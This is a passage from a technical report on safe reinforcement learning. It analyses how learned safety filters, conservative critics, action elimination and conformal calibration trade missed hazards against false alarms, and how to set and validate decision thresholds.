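The proof fails here because it must also evaluate the policy that would be best under a correct fear model. That policy goes through the corridor, but the proof measures the model's errors only on states that the cautious policy visits. A valid guarantee would need examples from the best policy's route, and an agent that has learned to avoid that route doesn't collect them.

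Random exploration can supply some of these examples. With ε-greedy exploration at 10% and four possible actions, the agent makes a particular random move 2.5% of the time, so it soon enters a one-square corridor and records that nothing happened. But if the corridor has five flagged squares and the policy turns back at each, the agent must make five such moves in a row, and the probability of that is about one in 100 million.

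### How many safe actions a learned filter refuses

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures false alarms in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and each maze contains a block in a random position. A learned filter judges the pushes in groups of five and brakes the ball if it flags a group as unsafe. The researchers set each filter's decision threshold so that it missed about 2% of unsafe actions.

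The three filters take different inputs. The first uses the planner's compressed version of the camera image and the ball's motion. The second uses a version trained for planning and safety together. The third has a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Planner's encoding | 30% | 39% | 61% |
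| Joint encoding | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Separate safety encoding | 16% | 72% | 22% |

(In the planner test, the last filter used a slightly different classifier, which refuses 19% of safe actions.)

The planner's encoding left out the block's position. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same action was unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. The filter using this encoding classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair, and in 484 pairs it rejected the action in both. More training examples wouldn't help this filter, because its input doesn't include the block's position.

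Mootz and colleagues also prove a minimum for such false alarms. They group similar situations and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and misses no unsafe actions must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. Such actions made up 96–97% of safe actions with the planner's encoding, but only 44–46% with the separate one. The trained filters refuse fewer because they can distinguish cases within a cell and because they miss 2% of unsafe actions. When the researchers lowered the permitted miss rate to 0.2%, refusals rose to 67% with the planner's encoding and 28% with the separate one.

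If the errors were independent, refusing even 16% of safe actions would leave a fixed path of 20 actions open only 3% of the time. The planner still reached 72% of goals, probably because it replans after every brake and can find small detours. It also reached 72% of goals without the filter, but the other 28% of runs then ended in a collision. With the filter, only about 6% of runs ended in a collision and 22% stalled. This planner was already trained, so refusals could only keep it from reaching goals. An agent that was still learning would also miss the experience it would have gained after the refused action.

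### Limiting caution to where it is needed

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic that is trained to overestimate the probability of failure. Training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the replay buffer. Its estimates are therefore especially high for actions that the agent favours but has rarely taken.

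Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* (2025) that this inflates estimates almost everywhere and leaves the agent with little information about which actions are safer. Their uncertain safety critic applies extra caution mainly where the critic is unsure. For each recorded step, it calculates an uncertainty u from how sensitive the critic's parameters are to that step. The weight on caution is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The weight is therefore 0 when u = 0 and 0.69 when u = 1, or 1.39 if the predicted cost is also above average.

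The loss printed in the short conference version by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) seems to have a sign reversed. Minimising it would lower the estimated cost of untried actions, which is the opposite of the caution the text describes.

This weighting could leave poorly covered regions permanently marked as dangerous, so the method adds a refinement step. It picks the most uncertain steps in a training batch and moves each cost estimate towards the average of its nearest confidently predicted neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 4, the new target is 1. A further term keeps the update small. This is reasonable where danger changes gradually, but a narrow hazard between two safe neighbours would get a low estimate. The refined steps come from the replay buffer, which holds only executed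 actions, so an action that the critic always blocks is never refined directly.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks with five training runs each. The results were clearest on CarButton2, where a car must press the correct button while avoiding 14 hazards and three wrong buttons. The cost budget was 5 per episode:

| Agent | Reward in training | Cost in training | Cost in deployment | Successful deployment runs |
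|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 7.5 | 10.3 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Standard critic | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Conservative critic | 6.5 | 6.5 | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain safety critic | 7.7 | 6.3 | 13.6 | 100% |

Cost alone is a poor measure of a safety critic. The agent with the standard critic had no safety violations in deployment because it achieved practically nothing. The uncertain safety critic let the agent do the task, but its cost was well over the budget. Bethell and colleagues report a 40% reduction in violations relative to the agent with no safety critic. Compared with the conservative critic, training cost fell by only about 3% on this task and rose by 8% on the easier button task. The method's advantage is that the agent earns more reward at a similar cost.

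Without the refinement step, the training reward on CarButton2 was nearly as high, at 7.5, but the cost was 8.0. The weighting therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in over-caution, while refinement mainly lowered the cost.

*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) addresses a filter whose design causes false alarms. The filter uses Q-values learned on related tasks and flags every action that scores below the average for its state, so it flags at least one action unless all score the same, even where nothing dangerous is nearby. If turning left and turning right each score 0.5 and moving forward scores 0.4, the average is 0.47, and the filter flags moving forward. The system then replaces a flagged action 95% of the time.

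Their remedy is to check the *state* first and restrict actions only if it looks unsafe, meaning that some action there could lead straight to a violation. As in ADVICE, a contrastive autoencoder separates safe examples from unsafe ones. Here it encodes each image as 50 numbers. The agent stores up to 100 encodings of unsafe states it has met. At each step, it compares the current state with ten of them, and the action filter runs only if the average distance is below 2.5.

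The test of the state check used three grid worlds with lava, where the only reward was for reaching the goal, with three training runs each. The agent with the original filter stayed near the start and received no reward. The agent with the state check explored the whole grid and reached the goal, though its results varied widely between runs on two of the maps. It entered lava more often than the agent with the original filter but much less often than unprotected agents. The filter's Q-values came from two of the three maps, so the test gives little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

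The state check can also cause misses, because the action filter does not run when a new kind of danger looks unlike anything in memory. Averaging the distances makes this worse, because a state identical to one stored danger may still be far from the other nine.

### When early caution is worth its price

An overcautious predictor may still be the right choice at the start of training, when it has learned little and the agent proposes the most unsafe actions. Suppose a flagged action opens a path that earns 1 unit of reward per episode over 100,000 episodes, but there is a 10% chance that the action is unsafe and causes an accident with a penalty of 50,000. Trying it then carries an expected penalty of 5,000. If other evidence will show whether the action is safe after 1,000 episodes, blocking it until then loses only 900 on average, since there is a 90% chance that the path was usable,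 so waiting is better. If no such evidence ever arrives, blocking loses 90,000 on average, and trying the action is better. But if the accident would kill someone, no number of completed episodes makes up for it, and a permanent block may be right.

Caution can speed up learning when accidents interrupt it. When Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk faster, it fell about 5% of the time with a safety critic and about three times as often without one. Training was faster and steadier with the critic because a fall ends the episode. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the critic led to fewer drops but worse performance, and the researchers acknowledge that the critic can be overly cautious.

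*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on a task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. With greater pessimism during learning, the agent satisfied its safety constraints more consistently without a significant loss of performance, though it performed best with lower pessimism.

Early caution can end only if the system gets information that the blocked agent can't collect, which might come from a simulator, a person or supervised trials of flagged actions. Designers can also limit the problem from the start by blocking an action only once the evidence against it is strong. Action elimination does this to avoid removing valid actions.

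In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a mentor to help an agent explore safely. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long run of good results, it therefore avoids new strategies that could plausibly end badly, and it hands control to the mentor if its predicted value falls below a fixed level. The mentor also guides exploration, less often over time. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with its best mentor shrinks towards zero. The guarantee doesn't cover strategies better than any mentor's, so an agent this cautious may never discover a good path that no mentor has taken.

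## Setting the decision threshold on the predictor's score

Lowering the decision threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the best setting depends on how much damage each kind of error does. It also depends on what the score means, because the chance of harm at a score of 0.5 is often far from 50%.

### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is unsafe, c the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a miss. If the system flags the action, it loses c when the action was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If it lets the action through, the expected cost is pL. Flagging is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

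p > c / (c + L).

If an accident and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the system should block an action that is 99.8% likely to be safe.

This rule assumes that the fallback does no harm. Blocking an action makes little sense if the fallback is more dangerous, so the threshold should be higher when the fallback can also cause an accident. If it does so with probability q, flagging adds an expected loss of qL, and the threshold rises to (c + qL) / (c + L). With q at 0.5% and the same c and L as before, the threshold is 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

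The rule also treats each decision as a one-off, so it undervalues what can be learned by trying an action. In the previous section's example, the agent tried to open the same door 500 times. If the door is safe, blocking every attempt loses 500c. Letting the agent try once loses L if the door is unsafe, but it shows whether the door is safe. With L at 1,000c, blocking is worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeds 500/1,500, or 33%.

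All of this requires someone to assign a numerical loss to the accident. When nobody can or should do that, designers can instead set a maximum acceptable miss rate or failure probability, as some of the methods below do.

### Correcting scores from balanced training

The cost rule applies to probabilities, but a predictor trained on balanced batches gives inflated scores. Suppose half of the training examples were unsafe, as in the batches for Lipton and colleagues' fear model, but only one action in 166 is unsafe in use, as with the fresh Pong agent. A score of 0.5 then means that cases with that score were equally common among the unsafe and safe training examples. In use, safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 165 to 1, so the true probability of harm for an action with that score is 1/166, or about 0.6%.

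For any score s from a half-unsafe training set, the corrected odds are

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × (unsafe share in use) / (safe share in use).

The table gives the corrected probabilities for the fresh Pong agent and for the careful one, which attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 observations:

| Score | Fresh agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.001% |
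| 0.9 | 5.2% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 37.5% | 0.1% |

If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the uncorrected score should be about 0.14 for the fresh agent and 0.99 for the careful one. Raising the threshold that much would be risky, though, because the calculation assumes that the careful agent's unsafe actions get the same scores as the fresh agent's did. In practice, the ones that remain after learning tend to be those the predictor scores too low. Keeping the lower threshold is safer unless false alarms are causing real trouble.

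Inflated scores also matter when a method uses them without a threshold. With a fear factor of 0.5, intrinsic fear lowers the learning target by 0.25 when the score is 0.5, whereas the corrected probability of 0.6% would lower it by only 0.003.

The correction accounts for the changed mix of safe and unsafe actions, but not for an overconfident predictor. Grouping held-out actions by corrected score and counting the unsafe ones in each group can reveal overconfidence. Among actions with a corrected score near 5%, about one in 20 should be unsafe.

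### Action elimination

A score of 0.7 may rest on thousands of similar examples or on almost none, and an ordinary threshold treats both cases alike. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush et al., 2018) describes action elimination, which also takes the amount of evidence into account. The method is meant for tasks with so many useless actions that an agent wastes most of its time on them. After each action, the environment returns an *elimination signal*, which is 1 if the action was invalid and 0 otherwise.

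The method describes each state by a list of numbers, x(s), and assumes that the expected signal for action a is a weighted sum of them, θₐ · x(s). It estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty, of strength λ, on large weights. The uncertainty of the estimate in state s is

w = √(β x(s)ᵀ V⁻¹ x(s)), where V = λI + Σ x xᵀ,

and the sum runs over all states in which the agent has tried a. As the agent tries the action in similar states, V grows and w shrinks. In unfamiliar kinds of state, w stays large. The factor β depends on how noisy the signal is and on δ, the permitted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected signal lies within w of the estimate for every action at every step.

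Valid actions have an expected signal of at most ℓ, and invalid ones have an expected signal of at least some higher value u. The agent removes an action only if

estimate − w > ℓ.

This makes it unlikely, with probability at most δ, that the agent ever removes a valid action.

To see how this works, suppose that x(s) is just the number 1 and λ is 1, and use the settings from the experiments, β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6. If the environment rejects an action every time, the numbers develop like this:

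| Rejections so far | Estimate | Estimate − w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The agent removes the action after the seventh rejection. If it compared the estimate itself with 0.6, it would remove the action after the second rejection.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that with this rule, Q-learning's values for valid actions still converge to the correct ones with probability at least 1 − δ, if the agent keeps trying every action it hasn't removed. The agent also tries each invalid action in a given state at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times. With the settings above and u = 1, this limit is 13. If the signal is noisy, β grows with the logarithm of time, and so does the limit.

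Ordinary Q-learning can need far more samples to rank an invalid action below the best one if the invalid action leaves the agent in the same state. The number of samples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁵, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this expression equals ten billion.

In practice, a neural network learns the features x(s) from the elimination signal. The features change during training, so the method periodically refits the linear model. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the expected signal is a weighted sum of the learned features.

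The main tests used Zork, a text adventure in which the player types commands and the game often replies that a command makes no sense. The researchers compared a DQN agent that eliminates actions with an ordinary one, with five runs each. In a short quest to find a jewelled egg, both did well when there were about 200 commands to choose from. With about 300 commands and a limit of 100 steps per episode, the eliminating agent learned considerably faster. In a longer quest with 215 commands, it clearly beat the ordinary agent and did about as well as an agent restricted to 35 relevant commands.

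In the full game, worth 350 points, the eliminating agent reached 39 points with 131 commands, while an earlier agent with about 150 commands reached 13.5. With 1,227 commands it reached 16, while another earlier agent with about 500 reached 8.8. These figures are averages of the best score in each run, so they overstate typical play. In a separate grid-world test, the method lost its advantage only when the signal was almost completely random, which suggests that it tolerates wrong labels.

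### Reversing the test when harm is irreversible

Action elimination protects against false alarms but lets the agent try unfamiliar actions. In the example above, an action that the agent has never tried has a lower bound of −0.71, so the agent may try it seven times before removing it. That is acceptable if the action is merely invalid, but not if it would destroy the robot on the first try.

For irreversible harm, the test has to work the other way round, and the system should allow an action only if

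estimate + w < limit.

An untried action then has an upper bound of 0.71, and the system blocks it. But in the same example, an action that has never caused harm needs about 200 safe tries to bring its upper bound below 5%, and about 5,000 to bring it below 1%. Since the system blocks the action, these tries have to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator or similar states in which the system already allows the action. The convergence proof also no longer applies, because it requires the agent to keep trying every valid action.

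A task can have both pointless and dangerous actions. If separate labels exist for the two, one can use the lower bound to remove pointless actions and the upper bound to permit dangerous ones.

### Conservative safety critics

The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, which deliberately overestimates danger, achieves a similar kind of caution. It learns its estimated failure probabilities, Q_C(s, a), only from a signal of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Its training loss is

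α × (average Q_C of stored actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions) + ½ × (usual squared error).

Minimising the first part produces the overestimate, and the weight α controls the size of the overestimate. The researchers set α to 0.5, and values of 0.05 and 5 gave nearly the same performance.

At each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it if Q_C is at most the threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest Q_C. One passage in the paper can be read as always drawing 100 actions and taking the one with the lowest Q_C, which would make the threshold irrelevant. The pseudo-code stops at the first action that passes, which makes more sense.

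The threshold moves during training. It is

(1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode and V is the share of episodes that failed in the previous round of data collection. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and V = 0.05, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The agent may then take an action only if its estimated probability of failure is at most 0.05%. If no episodes failed in the last round, the threshold doubles to 0.1%.

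If V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative. With V at 0.15, for example, it is −0.0005. Since no probability is negative, every action fails the test, and the agent always takes the lowest-risk action out of 100 draws. This is a reasonable response to a bad round, provided the critic ranks the actions correctly. The same thing happens at the start, because the algorithm sets V equal to χ before the first round. This makes the threshold zero, so the agent at first follows the rankings of a critic that has learned almost nothing.

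The factor 1 − γ spreads the remaining allowed risk, χ − V, over the episode. With γ at 0.99, the discounted future is equivalent to about 100 steps, so if each step adds at most 0.05% to the risk, together they add at most 5%, which equals χ − V. The proof only needs to limit the risk that an action *adds* compared with the policy's average action, but the algorithm applies the limit to the action's whole estimated risk, which is stricter. For example, if the average action in some state has a 2% chance of ending in failure, an action with a 1% chance makes the agent safer but still fails the test.

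The main theorem limits the failure probability of the updated policy. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in V, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk in any state. (This δ is unrelated to the δ in action elimination.) The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one.

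With the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that last term is about 1,400 × ε_C. The limit is then far above 100% unless ε_C is tiny or the overestimate Δ cancels the term. The paper conservatively assumes that ε_C is at most 2, and by its formula Δ must then exceed 28 to keep the failure probability below χ. But the estimates are probabilities capped at 1, so Δ can't exceed 2. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the agents in the experiments. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate and the agent sometimes has to take an action above the threshold.

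The experimental results are better evidence for the method. The simulated tasks were steering a point or a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it or leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged robot. Over four runs per task with χ at 0.03, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Two of the other methods also eventually came close to zero failures, but much later than the conservative critic.

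Lowering χ reduced failures but slowed learning. With χ at zero, agents still had quite a few failures at first, though the failure rate fell quickly over about 500 episodes. The threshold is never positive when χ is zero, so these agents must have relied almost entirely on taking the lowest-risk action. They still learned the tasks, which suggests that the critic's ranking of actions matters at least as much as the exact threshold.

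### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving safe mode

When a flag switches control to a safe policy, the system also needs a rule for returning control. With a single threshold, an agent near the boundary can alternate constantly between policies. Using one threshold to switch to the safe policy and another to switch back can prevent this. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) tested this approach on exploring agents.

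A safety policy is first trained in simulation, along with critics that predict how many steps it would need to bring the system back to a safe region. The safety policy takes over when the average of the worst 10% of these predictions exceeds an upper threshold. The exploring policy gets control back once the average for its own proposed action falls below a lower threshold. If the critics predict that the system will come too close to a limit, such as the edge of the track, the number of steps is set to the maximum of 500.

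The system decides whether the safety policy should take over by evaluating that policy's action, not the exploring policy's. In normal operation, the agent therefore executes the exploring policy's actions without checking them first. The threshold must leave enough margin for the safety policy to recover from one bad step, and probably several.

In a version of Cart-Pole where the cart had to reach different positions, the results were:

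| Enter / leave safe mode | Mistakes | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 steps | None in any run | Very few |
| 70 / 70 steps | Far too many | More |
| 70 / 30 steps | At most 27 per run | About 70% |

An agent without protection reached about 98% of goals but made far more mistakes. On a simulated drone, by contrast, equal thresholds were the safest, and separate thresholds seemed to make the drone unstable. Separate thresholds are therefore worth testing, but they aren't a safe default.

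The choice of safety policy mattered at least as much. On Cart-Pole, with the same 70/30 thresholds, one pretrained policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a run. Every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so the system had detected the danger, but too late for that policy to recover. The critics disagreed strongly before a typical failure, and Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using this disagreement in the switching rule.

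### Confidence intervals as triggers

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) compares monitors that act on the upper bound, the estimate or the lower bound of the predicted risk. The monitor is used on agents that have finished training, so the results don't directly cover exploration. It groups similar Q-values, records which groups have come up so far in the episode, and estimates the probability of a violation with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The bounds come from the spread of the trees' predictions.

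They ran 1,000 episodes of each task, with a threshold of 50%. The table gives the average step at which the monitor raised an alarm, followed by the number of false alarms:

| Task | Upper bound | Estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | 21.0 (2) | 32.5 (1) | 44.4 (1) |
| Cart-Pole | 41.4 (11) | 48.8 (2) | 56.9 (0) |
| Highway driving | 4.0 (46) | 4.2 (40) | 3.6 (38) |

In Mountain-Car and Cart-Pole, using the upper bound gave earlier warnings but caused a few false alarms, and the monitor caught every violation. The highway figures look odd because the upper bound always crosses the threshold at least as early as the lower bound. Presumably the lower bound flags only the clearest cases, and the average covers only episodes with an alarm.

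The monitor also did worst on highway driving. With the upper bound, it caught 40 of 59 collisions, a miss rate of 32%, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct. The weighted average of its scores for safe and unsafe episodes was still about 97%, because most episodes were safe.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried thresholds of 25% and 75%. The lower threshold gave earlier alarms but more false ones, and the higher gave later alarms but fewer false ones. They recommend about 50% as a balance. But by the cost rule, 50% is right only if a collision and a false alarm are equally bad. If a collision is 100 times worse, the threshold should be about 1%.

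The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Its width is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of trees, so a forest with 100 times as many trees has an interval a tenth as wide, even with no new data. The width measures how precisely the forest has averaged its trees, and gives little indication of whether they are all wrong in an unfamiliar situation. The interval in action elimination is better in this respect because it narrows only when the agent collects relevant experience.

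### How much pessimism to use

The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* also links caution to experience, but gives the agent a safety budget, d, for each episode. A safe policy takes over if

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic estimate of future cost ≥ d,

where t is the number of steps taken. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and the safe policy handles everything afterwards. This is much less restrictive than requiring the agent's own, half-trained policy to stay within the budget.

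The method is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for uncertainty, which it measures by how much several learned models of the environment disagree. Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 15, the safe policy would probably add 6, and the disagreement totals 2 (ignoring discounting). If disagreement has a weight of 1, the total is 23 and the agent may continue, but if the weight is 3, the total is 27, which exceeds the budget, so the safe policy takes over.

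The paper proves that with a large enough weight, the agent's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, though the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it. The proof assumes that the safe policy really is safe and that the models' stated uncertainty covers the truth. The required weight is very large. With γ = 0.99 and a state of four numbers, it is 297 times a factor that depends on the costs, the noise and the confidence level. A smaller weight may work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

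The weight therefore still has to be chosen partly by testing, as in the pole-balancing task described earlier. Unlike a fixed safety margin, this caution fades where the agent gains experience, because the models disagree less as they are trained on more data. The agent handed over control less often as training went on, but only when simulated practice runs ended at the point where the safe policy would take over. Otherwise, the agent got no signal to avoid takeovers and its costs stayed high.

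The starting policy can also be quite cautious without hurting final performance. On one navigation task, agents that started from three safe policies with different levels of pessimism all stayed within the limits and performed about equally well in the end. On a real remote-controlled car driving around tyres, the method roughly doubled its starting policy's reward over five runs and met the safety constraint throughout.

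### Conformal calibration

Designers who want to limit the miss rate directly can use *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from the scores of n held-out unsafe actions. They multiply the highest acceptable miss rate, α, by n + 1 and round down to get k. They then set the threshold just below the k-th lowest score.

The reasoning is simple. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the other n, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The predictor misses it only if its score is among the k lowest, which has a probability of k/(n + 1), and that is at most α. (Ties can only lower this probability.)

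With the 40 unsafe actions in the example at the start of this report and α at 5%, k is 2. The threshold goes just below the second-lowest score, and the expected miss rate is at most 2/41, or 4.9%. With α at 1%, k is 0, and the predictor has to flag every action to meet the limit. Meeting a 1% limit without flagging everything requires at least 99 unsafe examples, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

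Only the order of the scores matters, so the method works as well with scores inflated by balanced training. It doesn't require a good predictor, but with a poor one the threshold will be so low that it flags most safe actions too.

The main assumption is that the calibration examples and the new unsafe actions are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. An agent that is still learning breaks this assumption, because it can drift towards unsafe actions with low scores. Consecutive frames from one accident are also a problem, because 40 frames from four accidents contain much less information than 40 frames from separate accidents.

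The limit also holds only on average. With 99 examples and the threshold just below the lowest score, the expected miss rate is 1%, but there is a 13.5% chance that the threshold misses more than 2% of unsafe actions. A predictor that misses 1% of all unsafe actions may also miss every unsafe action of a rare kind.

### Why weaker predictors need more caution

At a given miss rate, the number of false alarms depends on how well the scores separate safe actions from unsafe ones. A common measure is the probability that a random unsafe action scores higher than a random safe one. This probability is 100% for a perfect predictor and 50% for one that scores actions at random.

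Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The share of safe actions that the predictor must flag is then:

| Chance of ranking a pair correctly | To catch 90% of unsafe actions | To catch 99% | To catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| 92% | 24% | 63% | 86% |
| 98% | 4% | 25% | 54% |
| 99.8% | 0.3% | 5% | 18% |

A predictor that ranks 98% of pairs correctly must still block more than half of safe actions to catch 99.9% of unsafe ones. Real scores only roughly follow this pattern. Applying it to the refusal rates that Mootz and colleagues measured at a 2% miss rate gives predictions for a 0.2% miss rate: their filters would refuse 62% of safe actions with the planner's encoding and 43% with the separate safety encoding. The measured figures were 67% and 28%, respectively.

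Weighing accidents against false alarms also leads to a more cautious threshold for a weaker predictor. If one action in 166 is unsafe and an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold flags 90% of safe actions for the weakest predictor in the table and 6% for the strongest. If blocking 90% of its safe actions keeps an agent from learning anything, the predictor needs better inputs or more training data, because a different threshold won't solve the problem.

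## Testing whether the predictor is reliable enough to consult

The validation threshold determines when a predictor is good enough to use as a safeguard, but researchers have published little about where to set it. Saunders and colleagues require only that the Blocker "performs well" on held-out data, and give no figure.

### Why accuracy is a poor test

The fresh Pong agent proposes an unsafe action about once in 166 steps, so a predictor that never flags anything is right 99.4% of the time. For the careful agent, with one unsafe attempt in 100,000 steps, the same useless predictor is right 99.999% of the time. The table compares it with a predictor that has 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate:

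| Unsafe actions | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | Accuracy of the predictor | Precision of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 96.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 166 | 99.4% | 95% | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 95% | 0.02% |

A validation threshold of 99% accuracy would reject this predictor for both Pong agents and accept one that never flags an action. Precision is not a much better test, because it falls from 95% to 0.02% without any change in the predictor. Many test sets contain about as many unsafe actions as safe ones, and high precision on such a set is weak evidence of precision in use. Precision still matters if a person has to review the flags. At the precision in the last row, that person would see about 5,100 false alarms for every correct flag.

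Recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in every row, so they are the figures to test. They can still change if the agent starts proposing different *kinds* of unsafe or safe actions.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. A test for invalid actions could instead give more weight to errors that change the agent's behaviour, as the training loss of Zabounidis and colleagues does. For unsafe actions this weighting is risky, because an agent may later favour an action it now ignores, as the Road Runner agent did.

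### A floor on recall and a ceiling on false alarms

A requirement on recall alone is easy to meet by flagging everything. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, report a blocker with 100% recall after 750 steps of training data. Its accuracy was only 55% and its precision 52%, which together imply that it flagged about 88% of safe actions. A usable test therefore needs a limit on each kind of error:

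1. Choose the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate before seeing any results.
2. Split the data by episode, so that all steps of an episode go either to training or to testing.
3. Fix the decision threshold using other data, and measure both error rates at that threshold.
4. Accept the predictor only if the upper confidence bounds on both error rates are within the limits.

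The minimum recall depends on how many accidents are tolerable. If the agent will make 1,000 unsafe attempts and one expected accident is acceptable, the predictor can miss at most 0.1% of them. The maximum false-alarm rate depends on the task. If the agent must follow a single fixed path of 20 actions, the rate can be at most about 0.26% for a 95% chance that none of them is wrongly flagged. An agent that can take small detours can tolerate a much higher rate.

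Splitting the training and test data by episode matters because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. A random split of steps may put step 101 of an episode in the training set and step 102 in the test set, and a predictor that has memorised the first will get the second right. Frames of the same accident also shouldn't count as separate examples.

The confidence bound is simple if the predictor misses nothing. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of no misses among n independent unsafe examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

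m = 3 / n.

Saunders and colleagues collected 120 unsafe examples in Pong. A perfect score on that many examples shows only that the miss rate is probably below 2.5%, and they needed most of them for training. If they had held out a fifth, a perfect score on those 24 would have shown only that the miss rate was probably below about 12%. The Pong Blocker then caught every catastrophe, so it was much better than any such test could have shown.

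Allowing a few misses makes the test less brittle but requires more data. These are the numbers of independent unsafe examples needed to show each level of recall with 95% confidence:

| Misses in the test | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The predictor in this report's first table missed 4 of 40 unsafe actions (10%), but its true miss rate could be as high as 21%.

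Demonstrating a 0.1% miss rate takes a lot of labeling time. At 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need about 111 hours to see 3,000 unsafe attempts by the fresh Pong agent, and 7.6 years without a break to see as many by the careful agent. A designer who needs that level of assurance has to get the examples from a simulator or from an agent that seeks out danger, and then argue that they resemble the attempts the real agent will make.

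Labelling only a sample of the unflagged actions takes less work than labelling them all. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of edits to collections of detection rules, estimated recall this way. It sorted the cases its own detector had not flagged into four groups, drew 15 from each for hand labelling, and multiplied each group's miss rate by the group's size.

The largest group of unflagged actions adds the most uncertainty to the estimated recall. Suppose a predictor has correctly flagged 900 unsafe actions and left a million actions unflagged, 10,000 of them near a hazard. A person labels 500 of the actions near the hazard and finds five unsafe, which suggests 100 misses in that group. Labeling 500 of the other 990,000 turns up none, so the estimated recall is 90%. But zero out of 500 is compatible with a rate of 0.6%, or about 5,900 further misses, so recall could be as low as 13%.

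### Repeated tests on the same data

When a predictor fails, its designers retrain it and test it again. Each new test on the same held-out data gives it another chance to pass by luck. A predictor with a true recall of 95% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-example test without a miss. If the designers retrain it ten times without improving it, and the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 39%.

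If the designers adjust the predictor until it catches the examples it missed, the next score shows only that they fixed those examples. *The Exclusion Ratchet* applies this reasoning to its own detector, whose definitions had changed twice because its output looked wrong. The hand labelling was meant as a separate check, and the labeller saw only the edits, not the messages explaining them.

The simplest solution is to use fresh held-out data for every test. If that is impractical, the designers can set a maximum number of tests, k, in advance and divide the 5% error allowance equally among them. The bound on the miss rate after a perfect score then becomes ln(k / 0.05) / n. For ten tests this is 5.3/n, so showing that the miss rate is at most 0.1% requires about 5,300 unsafe examples instead of 3,000. The correction is valid only if the designers learn nothing from a failed test except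 that it failed, because they could use even the number of misses to guide the next version.

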